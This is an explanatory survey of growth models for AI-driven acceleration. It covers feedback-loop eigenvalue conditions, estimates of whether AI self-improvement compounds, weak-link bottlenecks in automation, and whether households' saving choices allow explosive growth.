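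A stock's growth rate rises whenever its flow grows faster than the stock. Stock i grows at gᵢ, and its flow grows at mᵢ₁g₁ + mᵢ₂g₂ + …, with one term for each stock. For one mix of growth rates, every flow grows at Λ times its stock's growth rate, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of percentages mᵢⱼ. If Λ is above one, every flow then grows faster than its stock, and all the growth rates rise. A different starting mix can delay the acceleration but can't prevent it, as long as every stock feeds every other, directly or indirectly, and the percentages stay constant.

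With two stocks, nobody needs to compute an eigenvalue. If neither stock would accelerate on its own, Λ is above one exactly when

m₁₂·m₂₁ > (1 − m₁₁)(1 − m₂₂).

The left side is the effect of one trip round the loop. The right side is the product of the amounts by which each stock falls short of accelerating on its own. For capital and ideas, ignoring depreciation, the inequality becomes σβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ), which is equivalent to γ > 1. In the earlier worked example, γ was 2, while Λ is about 1.21. Λ and γ cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ, so a value of Λ from one paper is not comparable with a value of γ from another.

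Take an invented industry with two research sectors, software and chips.

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software improvements arrive | 0.7% faster | 0.4% faster |
| Chip improvements arrive | 0.2% faster | 0.5% faster |

The shortfalls are 0.3 for software and 0.5 for chips, and their product is 0.15. The cross-effects multiply to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is less than 0.15, so growth eventually slows (Λ is 0.9). If AI takes over much of chip design, so that 1% better software speeds up chip research by 0.6% instead of 0.2%, the cross-effects multiply to 0.24 and Λ rises to 1.1. Improving both software and chips by 1% then raises each flow by 1.1% and each growth rate by 0.1%, as in the one-variable model with h = 0.1. If both sectors start out improving at 50% a year, their levels become infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20 years.

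The same arithmetic applies to companies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers a small gain in AI capability, which makes later research more productive but also makes the next gain harder to find. When the ratio of the boost to the added difficulty is above one, the gain's effects compound from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the ratio is 0.7 inside each of two labs, and the other lab's progress adds 0.4 to each through shared software, published results and staff who change jobs. Neither lab could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a combined ratio of 1.1. Measuring the ratio inside one lab could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole industry.

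### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, output reaches a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

Even 5% automation in another sector can be decisive when software research is already close to sustaining its own acceleration. If software research is past that point, progress elsewhere affects only the timing. Suppose 5% automation means that 1% better software speeds up research elsewhere by 0.05%, and that the other sector's shortfall is 0.5, as for chips above. If full automation has left software with a shortfall of 0.3, the loop between the sectors can close the gap only if 1% of progress elsewhere speeds up software research by more than 3%, which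 is hard to believe. If the software shortfall is only 0.03, the required effect falls to 0.3%.

The date of the blow-up also depends on how fast AI is improving when the loop closes. In the one-variable model, the time until the blow-up is 1/(h·g₀). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is a continuous growth rate of 110%. At that rate, h = 0.15 produces a blow-up in six years. With the same h, an economy growing at 3% would take 222 years. So a calibration to AI trends can produce an early date even if the loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold.

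Burtsev adds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast a gain can compound. More compute or more researchers speed up progress, but they don't change whether a gain compounds, because they scale the boost and the added difficulty equally. If the ratio of boost to added difficulty is 1.5 and a new generation takes half a year to develop, the effect of a gain grows at a continuous rate of at most ln(1.5)/0.5, or 81% a year, however much compute or however many researchers a lab adds.

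### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as graphs. Each arrow runs from an input to an output it helps produce and has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. When only one stock accumulates, growth accelerates if the strengths of all its loops add up to more than one.

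The stock in the basic model is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to train a model of given ability. (The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.) Past improvements affect new ones directly, with elasticity φ. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. This second effect is the "core" loop. Suppose that φ is 0.4, that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.8%, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%, the total is 1.04 and growth speeds up.

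The calculation holds human labour and computing power fixed and does not take into account whether people still work in the lab. In this model, machines able to design better machines may not produce an intelligence explosion, because even fully automated research can run into diminishing returns. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of such an explosion in 1965, thought these machines would "unquestionably" produce one.

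With economic loops, several stocks accumulate and the simple sum no longer works. Cunningham and colleagues show that the eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum of three terms. For example, suppose φ is 0.5, 1% better algorithms raise capability by 1%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.3%.

- The core loop contributes 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.
- If 1% more capability raises output by 0.3%, the extra output pays for more training compute. If that compute raises capability as much as better algorithms do, this loop contributes 0.3.
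- Output also pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. If 1% more of it speeds up research by 0.5%, this adds 0.3 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3.

The total is 1.2, although the core loop alone is well below that. Output can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. A company that sells more can buy more chips long before AI has a visible effect on GDP, so part of the economic loop is already running.

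### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To compare the core loop with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one measure of research effort. The condition becomes a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

If algorithmic efficiency has grown steadily, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 is associated with a 6.5-point increase on the index, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

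Capability's effect on research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence on the actual figure, so they infer it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time found no clear productivity gain from AI. By April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required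 a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff were describing their own tasks and labour is only part of what research needs. But the 9% is an average, and they expect the effect per point to rise as models improve. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, each of those points was worth more than 17%, which is above the threshold.

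The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year, instead of threefold, for all the software that goes into a model. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate meets it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a figure of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which would raise the threshold above 40%. The 9% estimate falls short unless algorithms are improving about sevenfold a year or faster.

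### How an acceleration can end

All of these tests are local. They show whether growth is speeding up at present, given today's elasticities, and the elasticities can change.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could lead to temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. At first, making that step 1% more efficient makes training as a whole 0.5% more efficient. Once the step is ten times as efficient, another 1% gain adds only 0.09%, and improving that step can never cut the original compute by more than half. If the loops through it start with a total strength of 1.2, of which 0.8 runs through capability, the total drops below one once the step is two thirds more efficient. Training as a whole never accelerates in this example, because each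 further gain in the step also contributes less to overall efficiency.

A low ceiling has a similar effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's computing power, it can become at most twice as fast.

In Burtsev's model, the whole field approaches a frontier. If the frontier is at 1, the difficulty of the next gain is 2/(1 − x), where x is the progress made so far. If the boost from better AI stays at 5, the ratio of boost to difficulty starts at 2.5 and falls to one at x = 0.6. Gains compound until that point and then fade. A major scientific advance could move the frontier and start the process again.

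Acceleration can also stay confined to one kind of work. The core loop needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms. Progress on algorithms is easy to verify, as in mathematics and much of programming, but training on such tasks may not make AI much better at other work. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate for some time without output accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

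### Efficiency and capability

In the models so far, a strong loop can make up for a weak one, but in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* this is impossible in the long run. Most models measure research effort as a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any leading researcher. This paper instead divides AI research into many tasks that are gross complements, and it holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed.

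Better technology then helps in two ways. It raises efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform. It also raises capability, the share β of tasks that AI can perform at all. Suppose that 1% better technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share, 1 − β, by μ%. In the notation used here, an explosion requires both

λη/(1 − φ) > 1 and λμ/((1 − e)(1 − φ)) > 1,

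where λ is again the effect of research effort on new ideas and e the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, the tasks that people still do limit research. Even with unlimited compute, the research effort possible with S researchers can't exceed S/(1 − β)^(1/(1−e)), where 1 − β is the human-only share of tasks. At the paper's value of e = 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold, but the share has to keep shrinking for the ceiling to keep rising. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them. Research effort then can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour.

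The rule that loops add up shows whether growth is accelerating now, but the smaller of the efficiency and capability conditions determines whether it accelerates in the long run. The paper's proof shows that, once AI can do most tasks, the effect of technology on research at any moment is close to a weighted average of the efficiency and capability effects. The weights depend on whether AI labour or human labour is scarcer. Suppose the efficiency condition stands at 0.8 and the capability condition at 3. With equal weights the average is 1.9, and growth accelerates. But as capability advances faster than efficiency, AI labour becomes the scarce input, the weight shifts to efficiency, and the average falls towards 0.8.

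The paper estimates both conditions from recent trends. In logarithmic terms, efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, which gives 1.07 for the efficiency condition. For capability, the paper uses the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The paper calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software, which gives 3.45 for the capability condition.

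Both conditions hold at these central figures. They also both hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs across published ranges. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency figure by 6% would prevent an explosion.

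### Limits to parallel research

Even if AI labour grows fast enough, a lab still has to be able to use it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine their results. Trammell therefore adds another stock, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or this technology.

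In a simple version, the flow of new ideas equals whichever is scarcer, research input or the tools for parallel work. Suppose both are equally scarce today and technology is improving by 50% a year. If 1% better technology brings 1.5% more research input, and the tools improve by as much, then h = 0.5 and the blow-up is four years away. If the tools improve by only 1.2%, h = 0.2 and the blow-up is ten years away. If they improve by only 1%, h = 0 and growth stays exponential however many AI researchers there are.

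Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge. Trammell expects this to give research a large one-time boost, which would raise the limit without making it grow faster afterwards. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for example by developing better judgement about which experiments to run.

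This weakens the usual evidence for an explosion. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, a standard model implies that automated research would accelerate. But Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the historical record shows little about what happens when researchers are plentiful. If algorithms have instead improved more slowly than research effort has grown, automated research with fixed compute will not explode in Trammell's model either.

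The best experiment would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time. A METR test that Cunningham and colleagues report comes fairly close. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to find improvements for about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed. The test doesn't separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem, and the agents' cost curve came from a single run.

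### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Automation of AI research | Loops counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | complete in software, 5% in other sectors | technological and economic | singularity within six years |
| Cunningham and colleagues | as in 2025 and 2026 | software only | 9% per point, with 15% needed |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | rising, never complete | software only | both conditions hold in 49% of simulations |

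Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions, so both groups could be right. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen after software research is fully automated, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already sustains an acceleration.

The two software-only papers differ less in their estimates than in their conclusions. They put the ratio of algorithmic progress to growth in research effort at 1.00 and 1.07. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used essentially this ratio, with a threshold of one, as its test for the case of fully automated research, and estimated it at between 1 and 4. Other central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

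Cunningham and colleagues reach a lower total because AI does not yet do most of the research. By their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms currently raises research effort by about 0.56%, but would raise it by about 1% if research were fully automated. Full automation would therefore bring the software loop roughly to the threshold, and a modest contribution from other sectors or rising revenue could push it past. This may be why Davidson and colleagues find an explosion with so little automation outside software.

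A ratio this close to one is sensitive to errors in the data, and both papers rely on growth rates from before AI did much research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows tenfold a year and algorithms still improve only threefold, the ratio is below one half, and even fully automated software research would not sustain an acceleration without help from other feedback loops. The ratio would be higher if the extra AI work has made algorithms improve much faster than threefold a year, but labs do not publish the figures needed to check. *Efficiency vs Capability* also leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back research however cheap AI labour becomes.

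## Whether tasks left to humans prevent the explosion

In the two-stock model, output can reach infinity at a finite date while people still do half of all tasks. This depends on an elasticity of substitution, e, of exactly one, which lets machines make up for any shortage of human work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on forecasts of AI-driven growth, traces most of the disagreement to this point. Economists tend to think that the tasks machines can't do, which they call bottlenecks or "weak links", will hold back everything else.

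### A ceiling on output

When e is below one, the exponents in the production function are negative, and it helps to write them that way:

Y = A·[α^(1/e)·K^(−(1−e)/e) + (1 − α)^(1/e)·L^(−(1−e)/e)]^(−e/(1−e)).

More capital shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second alone. However many machines the economy has, output therefore stays below

A·L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−e)).

Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks, e is 0.5, and A and L are both 1. Output then has a ceiling of 1/0.1², or 100. With nine machines per worker, every task gets the same input, and output is 10. The last column shows an economy with e = 1, scaled to start from the same output.

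| Machines per worker | Output, e = 0.5 | Workers' share of income, e = 0.5 | Output, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 90 | 53 | 53% | 79 |
| 900 | 92 | 92% | 631 |
| 9,000 | 99 | 99% | 5,012 |

The first tenfold increase in machines raises output fivefold, and the third raises it by 8%. Workers do a tenth of the tasks but come to earn nearly all the income, because their work is the scarce input.

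The ceiling on output rises only in proportion to productivity, A. If machines do 90% of tasks and A rises by 1% a year, long-run growth is 10% when e, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one, but only 1% when e is below one.

In *Efficiency vs Capability*, research effort has the same kind of ceiling. So as long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks in both production and research, and e is below one in both, this model has no explosion, whatever the other parameters. (*Data-Driven Automation* describes an exception, in which accumulating data can cause an explosion even though tasks are complements.)

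If machines take over all of research but only part of production, an explosion is possible again. Extra capital then adds almost nothing to output directly, so the loop strength is σβ/(1 − φ), as it would be with α = 0. With σ = 1, it is 1/3 or 3/5 under the two estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, both well below one.

### The race between automation and capital

The ceiling rises if machines keep taking over human tasks. If they take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share 1 − α shrinks at rate q and the ceiling rises at rate q/(1 − e). With q = 2% and e = 0.5, the ceiling rises by 4% a year, even if A never changes.

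The economy also needs enough machines to do the newly automated tasks. When nearly all income comes from machines, capital grows at its fastest rate, which is the AK model's sA − δ. In the long run, output grows at the lower of these two rates. The table uses the earlier saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, with A = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Human tasks automated each year (q) | Growth of the ceiling | Fastest growth of capital | Long-run growth of output | Wages |
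|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 15% | 4% | rise 4% a year |
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | rise 10% a year |
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% | rise 10% a year |
| 20% | 40% | 15% | 15% | stop rising |

Wages grow at (g − q)/e, where g is the growth rate of output, so they rise only if output grows faster than machines take over tasks. In the last row, automation frees workers faster than the economy can build machines to complement them. Workers' wages drop to the rental price of a machine and stay there, since a worker can always do a machine's task.

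Aghion and colleagues use the case with a constant q to explain how two centuries of automation could coincide with steady growth. If productivity A also improves at a constant rate, that rate adds to q/(1 − e), and growth stays constant. Growth keeps rising only if q keeps rising or machines take over every production task, in which case the AK model applies and growth rises for as long as A does. Automating research gradually has a similarly mild effect. If machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining research tasks each year and the number of researchers is fixed, ideas grow at q/((1 − e)(1 − φ)), which is 2% a year for q = 2%, e = 0.5 and φ = −1. Output reaches infinity only if the feedback from ideas to automation is strong enough to speed automation up, or if machines take over both production and research completely.

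Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) connects q to the complexity of human tasks. It ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines handle ever more complex ones. Suppose the complexity that machines can handle grows by 10% a year. If the share of tasks more complex than i is proportional to i^(−0.2), so that very complex tasks are fairly common, q is a constant 2% and growth is constant. If complex tasks are much rarer than that, q rises over time, and growth rises with it until capital becomes the limit. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it at a finite date and wages collapse. Even then, growth only settles at the AK rate, unless machines also automate technological progress, which keeps A rising.

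Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are enough very complex tasks, but may fall long before full automation if capital accumulates too slowly. Households in their model choose how much to save, which changes the maximum growth rate of capital, but wages still depend on whether capital keeps up with automation.

### Automation in the United States since 1950

These conditions depend on e and q. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate q from American data and set e at 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those studies also pick up firms switching tasks from workers to machines. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though a chip today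 has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti start their accounting from total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They measure this difference in improvement rates in three steps.

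1. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This concentrated workers on fewer tasks, which at e = 0.3 raised their effectiveness by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year.
2. The effectiveness of labour actually grew by 2.3% a year. People's improvement at their own tasks, together with all other sources of productivity, therefore contributed about −0.1%.
3. Better machines must account for the remaining 1.3 points. Machines do tasks that earn 35% of income, so their productivity must have grown about 3.6 points a year faster than people's.

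Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had improved just as fast. The tasks done by machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42%. Productivity growth would have been 87% lower, a loss of about 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points. In agriculture it would have been 28% lower. Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced later productivity growth by 20% in the computer industry and 57% in car manufacturing.

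The 87% is a lower bound, as Jones and Tonetti call it, only if their inputs are right. With e = 0.1 the figure is 57%, and with e = 0.5 it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs, and that inventors would have improved machines just as fast if machines had fewer uses.

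The automation rate is the weakest input. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the result almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti called this step the weak link in their January 2026 draft, which attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to automation.

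The 87% comes from the March 2026 draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. They published a new version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November. A day later, Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reported a result from it: if productivity in tasks worth 1% of GDP drops to a tenth of its level, output falls by 68%. The production function gives that number when the elasticity, e, is 0.2. With the March value of 0.3, output would fall by 39%. So the new version probably uses a lower elasticity, and if nothing else changed, the 87% would drop to around 70%.

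### How long weak links delay an acceleration

With e = 0.3, perfect automation of a few tasks raises output only slightly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines could do everything software now does, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 2%, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth.

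That second figure is too low as a forecast because it leaves the cognitive workers, about half the workforce, idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, and higher once firms had built more machines for them to work with.

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which people and machines produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They calibrate it in two ways. The first assumes that machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of the private business sector since 1950. The second assumes that they improve at the pace of the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

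Each calibration has three variants. People may keep 3% of tasks forever, machines may take over everything at a finite date, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the last variant, capital's share of income, κ, settles at about 36%, and the loop strength is

γ = (p + c·κ/(1 − κ))/(1 − φ).

Here p is the percentage by which people become more productive when the stock of ideas is 1% larger, and c is the same percentage for machines. Jones and Tonetti use p = 0.5 and φ = −2. For the private business sector, c is 4.13 and γ is 0.95, and for the computer industry, c is 9.96 and γ is 2.06.

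| | Whole economy improves like private business | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long run, human share shrinking to zero | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

In the first column, growth accelerates so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The three variants are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from this century's growth data whether an explosion was coming. Even in the second column, where the loop is twice as strong as an explosion requires, the last weak links take about 40 years to disappear. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth doesn't explode in either column and eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

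The private business economy is very close to the threshold. If capital's share settled at 38% instead of 36%, γ would exceed one and growth would eventually explode. The actual share in 2023 was 42%. The difference hardly matters for the next few decades, when growth is slow either way, but the 19% is not a reliable long-run estimate because of it.

The fast column has a different problem, which is that it starts with growth of 4.2%, compared with 2% in the other column. It describes an economy in which all kinds of machines have already been improving like computers. AI could create such an economy, but the calibration contains no data on AI to show how soon.

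*weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, accepts much of this reasoning but predicts much earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It quotes a fast scenario from the paper in which growth reaches 13% by then, compared with 9.6% in the March draft. The explosion therefore takes decades in this model as much because of the historical pace of automation as because of weak links.

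### The case for growth of 4 to 5%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline. They are arguing against forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has mentioned growth of 10 to 15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect the economy to double, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s.

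Moll and Imas suggest first guessing how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after 30 years. They agree that a textbook growth model can produce such growth, but only if five assumptions all hold.

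**Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.** In Jones and Tonetti's framework with e = 0.3, sustained growth of 10% requires machines to take over about 7% of the remaining human tasks every year, four times the rate since 1950. At that pace, they would take over about two thirds of the work people still do within 15 years. Those who expect faster growth think AI can do this because, unlike earlier machines, it can learn almost any task. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The paper describes this scenario as extreme, and in its modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. It illustrates what each pace of automation would imply, not which pace is likely.

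**An explosion requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** Moll and Imas doubt they will, because consumers also want goods that depend on personal relationships, messy jobs or scarce materials. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated goods, whose output grows by 20% a year, and half on other goods, whose output grows by 2%. GDP then grows by 11%. But if e between the two kinds of goods is 0.5, automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 14% after ten years, and GDP growth drops to 4.6%. With e = 2, spending would shift towards the automated goods, and growth would rise to about 15%. Evidence on computers favours the lower value, but computers could not replace a whole worker, and a machine that could might be a much better substitute.

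**Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest enough to produce it.** In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, investment is 20% of output and depreciation is 5% a year, so capital grows by 3% a year. For capital to grow by 10% a year, investment would have to rise to 37.5% of output, or machines would have to yield almost twice as much output per unit of capital as today. An optimist can answer that automation raises the return on capital, which gives firms a reason to invest more. That leaves open whether households would save enough to fund the investment.

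**AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.** Weak links slow an economy's growth and also make it vulnerable, because damage to one essential task can stop many others. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. The 68% drop that Neely reports shows how large the loss can be, whereas a tenfold improvement in the same tasks raises output by less than 1%. That drop is the immediate effect, before anyone has time to respond. Firms can add backup systems or move people to the broken task, so a short failure need not have much effect on growth over a decade. Neely doubts that backups are enough, because people lose the skills to do a task by hand once machines do it reliably.

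**One assumption is that AI will automate research and that technology will accelerate as a result.** The models of feedback between software, chips and revenue give the strongest argument that this could happen soon. But research has human bottlenecks too. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert. This assumption may be less necessary than the others, since growth in the earlier AK example is 15% a year without any technical progress.

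Fast growth requires all five conditions, but they are closely linked. AI that could automate research would probably automate many other jobs too, and high returns in an automated economy would attract investment. The probability that all five hold could therefore be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be 33% if each had an 80% chance.

Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if it grew by 12% a year, so the bet tests the most dramatic forecasts but provides little evidence about their own baseline.

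## When households' choices are consistent with explosive growth

The proof that output reaches infinity when γ is above one takes the saving rate as given. In an equilibrium, households choose that rate, and their choice depends on the returns that explosive growth would bring. They may save enough to sustain that growth. But they may also have no best choice, because a household can improve on any plan by putting off more consumption, and in that case the model has no equilibrium.

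Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, noticed the same gap in the growth models of the 1960s. Many described research and saving without giving households an explicit objective, so the question of whether a best plan exists never came up.

### A return that is too high

The problem is simplest in the AK model, in which machines do everything. Suppose the net return on capital r is 20% a year and impatience ρ is 2%. Consumption then grows at the rate g = (r − ρ)/θ.

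With θ = 2, consumption grows by 9% a year. The household consumes 11% of its capital each year and reinvests the rest of its 20% return, so capital grows by 9% too. Since r is greater than g, the transversality condition holds. Ott and Deeken (2011) point out in *Endogenous Growth Theory* that the household's problem in this model is concave, so a path that satisfies these conditions is the best plan.

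With θ = 0.5, the rule gives consumption growth of 36% a year. No plan can follow it, because capital grows by at most 20% a year.

Combining the consumption rule with r > g gives the general condition for a best plan to exist:

ρ > (1 − θ)r.

If θ is at least one, the condition holds for any positive return. If θ is below one, the return must be below ρ/(1 − θ), which is 4% when θ is 0.5 and 10% when θ is 0.8. At a return of 20%, θ must exceed 0.9. Angeletos, in *Endogenous Growth I*, expresses the condition as an upper limit on productivity. Above that limit, a planner could attain infinite utility, so the planner's problem is no longer well defined. Automation can therefore eliminate an economy's equilibrium by raising the return on capital, even if preferences don't change.

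Total utility becomes infinite when the utility from consumption grows faster than impatience discounts it. In these models, a household that consumes c gets utility of c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) at each moment. If its consumption grows at rate x, its discounted utility changes at the rate (1 − θ)x − ρ. With θ = 0.5 and ρ = 2%, this is positive whenever x is above 4%. If a household consumes 10% of its capital a year and lets the rest of the return accumulate, its consumption grows by 10% a year. Its discounted utility then rises by 3% a year forever, so the total is infinite. The total is also infinite for a household that consumes only 5% of its capital a year, so we can't rank the two plans by total utility.

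This can't happen when θ is above one. Utility is then negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so even unlimited consumption adds only a finite amount to it.

### Comparing plans with infinite utility

Economists have two main substitutes for total utility. The first is the overtaking criterion. One plan overtakes another if its cumulative utility, counted from today, is higher at every date after some point. Neither plan's total utility has to be finite.

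The criterion works well when the economy's technology limits consumption. Take the earlier Solow economy, where output per worker is k^(1/3) and depreciation is 5%, and suppose that households have no impatience. If they stay at eight units of capital, they consume 1.60 a year forever. If they save more for a while to build up 17.2 units, they can consume 1.72 a year from then on. Both totals are infinite, but the second plan overtakes the first because a temporary sacrifice brings a permanent gain. No capital stock supports higher permanent consumption than 17.2 units, so households can't keep improving on the plan by saving more.

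Groth (2016), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, finds that the criterion also works in a borderline case with steady technical progress, where impatience is just too weak to keep total utility finite. The best plan again leads to the capital stock that supports the highest sustainable consumption path.

In the AK example with θ = 0.5, the criterion fails to identify a best plan. A plan with 15% growth overtakes one with 10% growth after about 24 years, and a plan with 19% growth overtakes the one with 15% after about 54 years. Every plan is overtaken by another that consumes a smaller share of capital, and the limit of this sequence is the worst plan of all, in which the household never consumes anything. Romer warned that increasing returns can make growth so fast that no optimum exists even under overtaking, and the AK example shows that this can happen with constant returns too.

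Some models of rising growth do have a best plan under overtaking, however. Suppose that machines do everything, productivity A rises by 3% a year and θ is exactly one, so that utility is the logarithm of consumption. The growth rate then rises forever, and with ρ = 2% total utility is infinite. But because utility is logarithmic, rising productivity adds the same amount to utility under every plan, and this amount cancels when the household compares two plans. The best plan under overtaking is to consume 2% of wealth a year, whatever the return. If θ is below one, the effect of rising productivity does not cancel, and no best plan exists once the return has risen permanently above ρ/(1 − θ).

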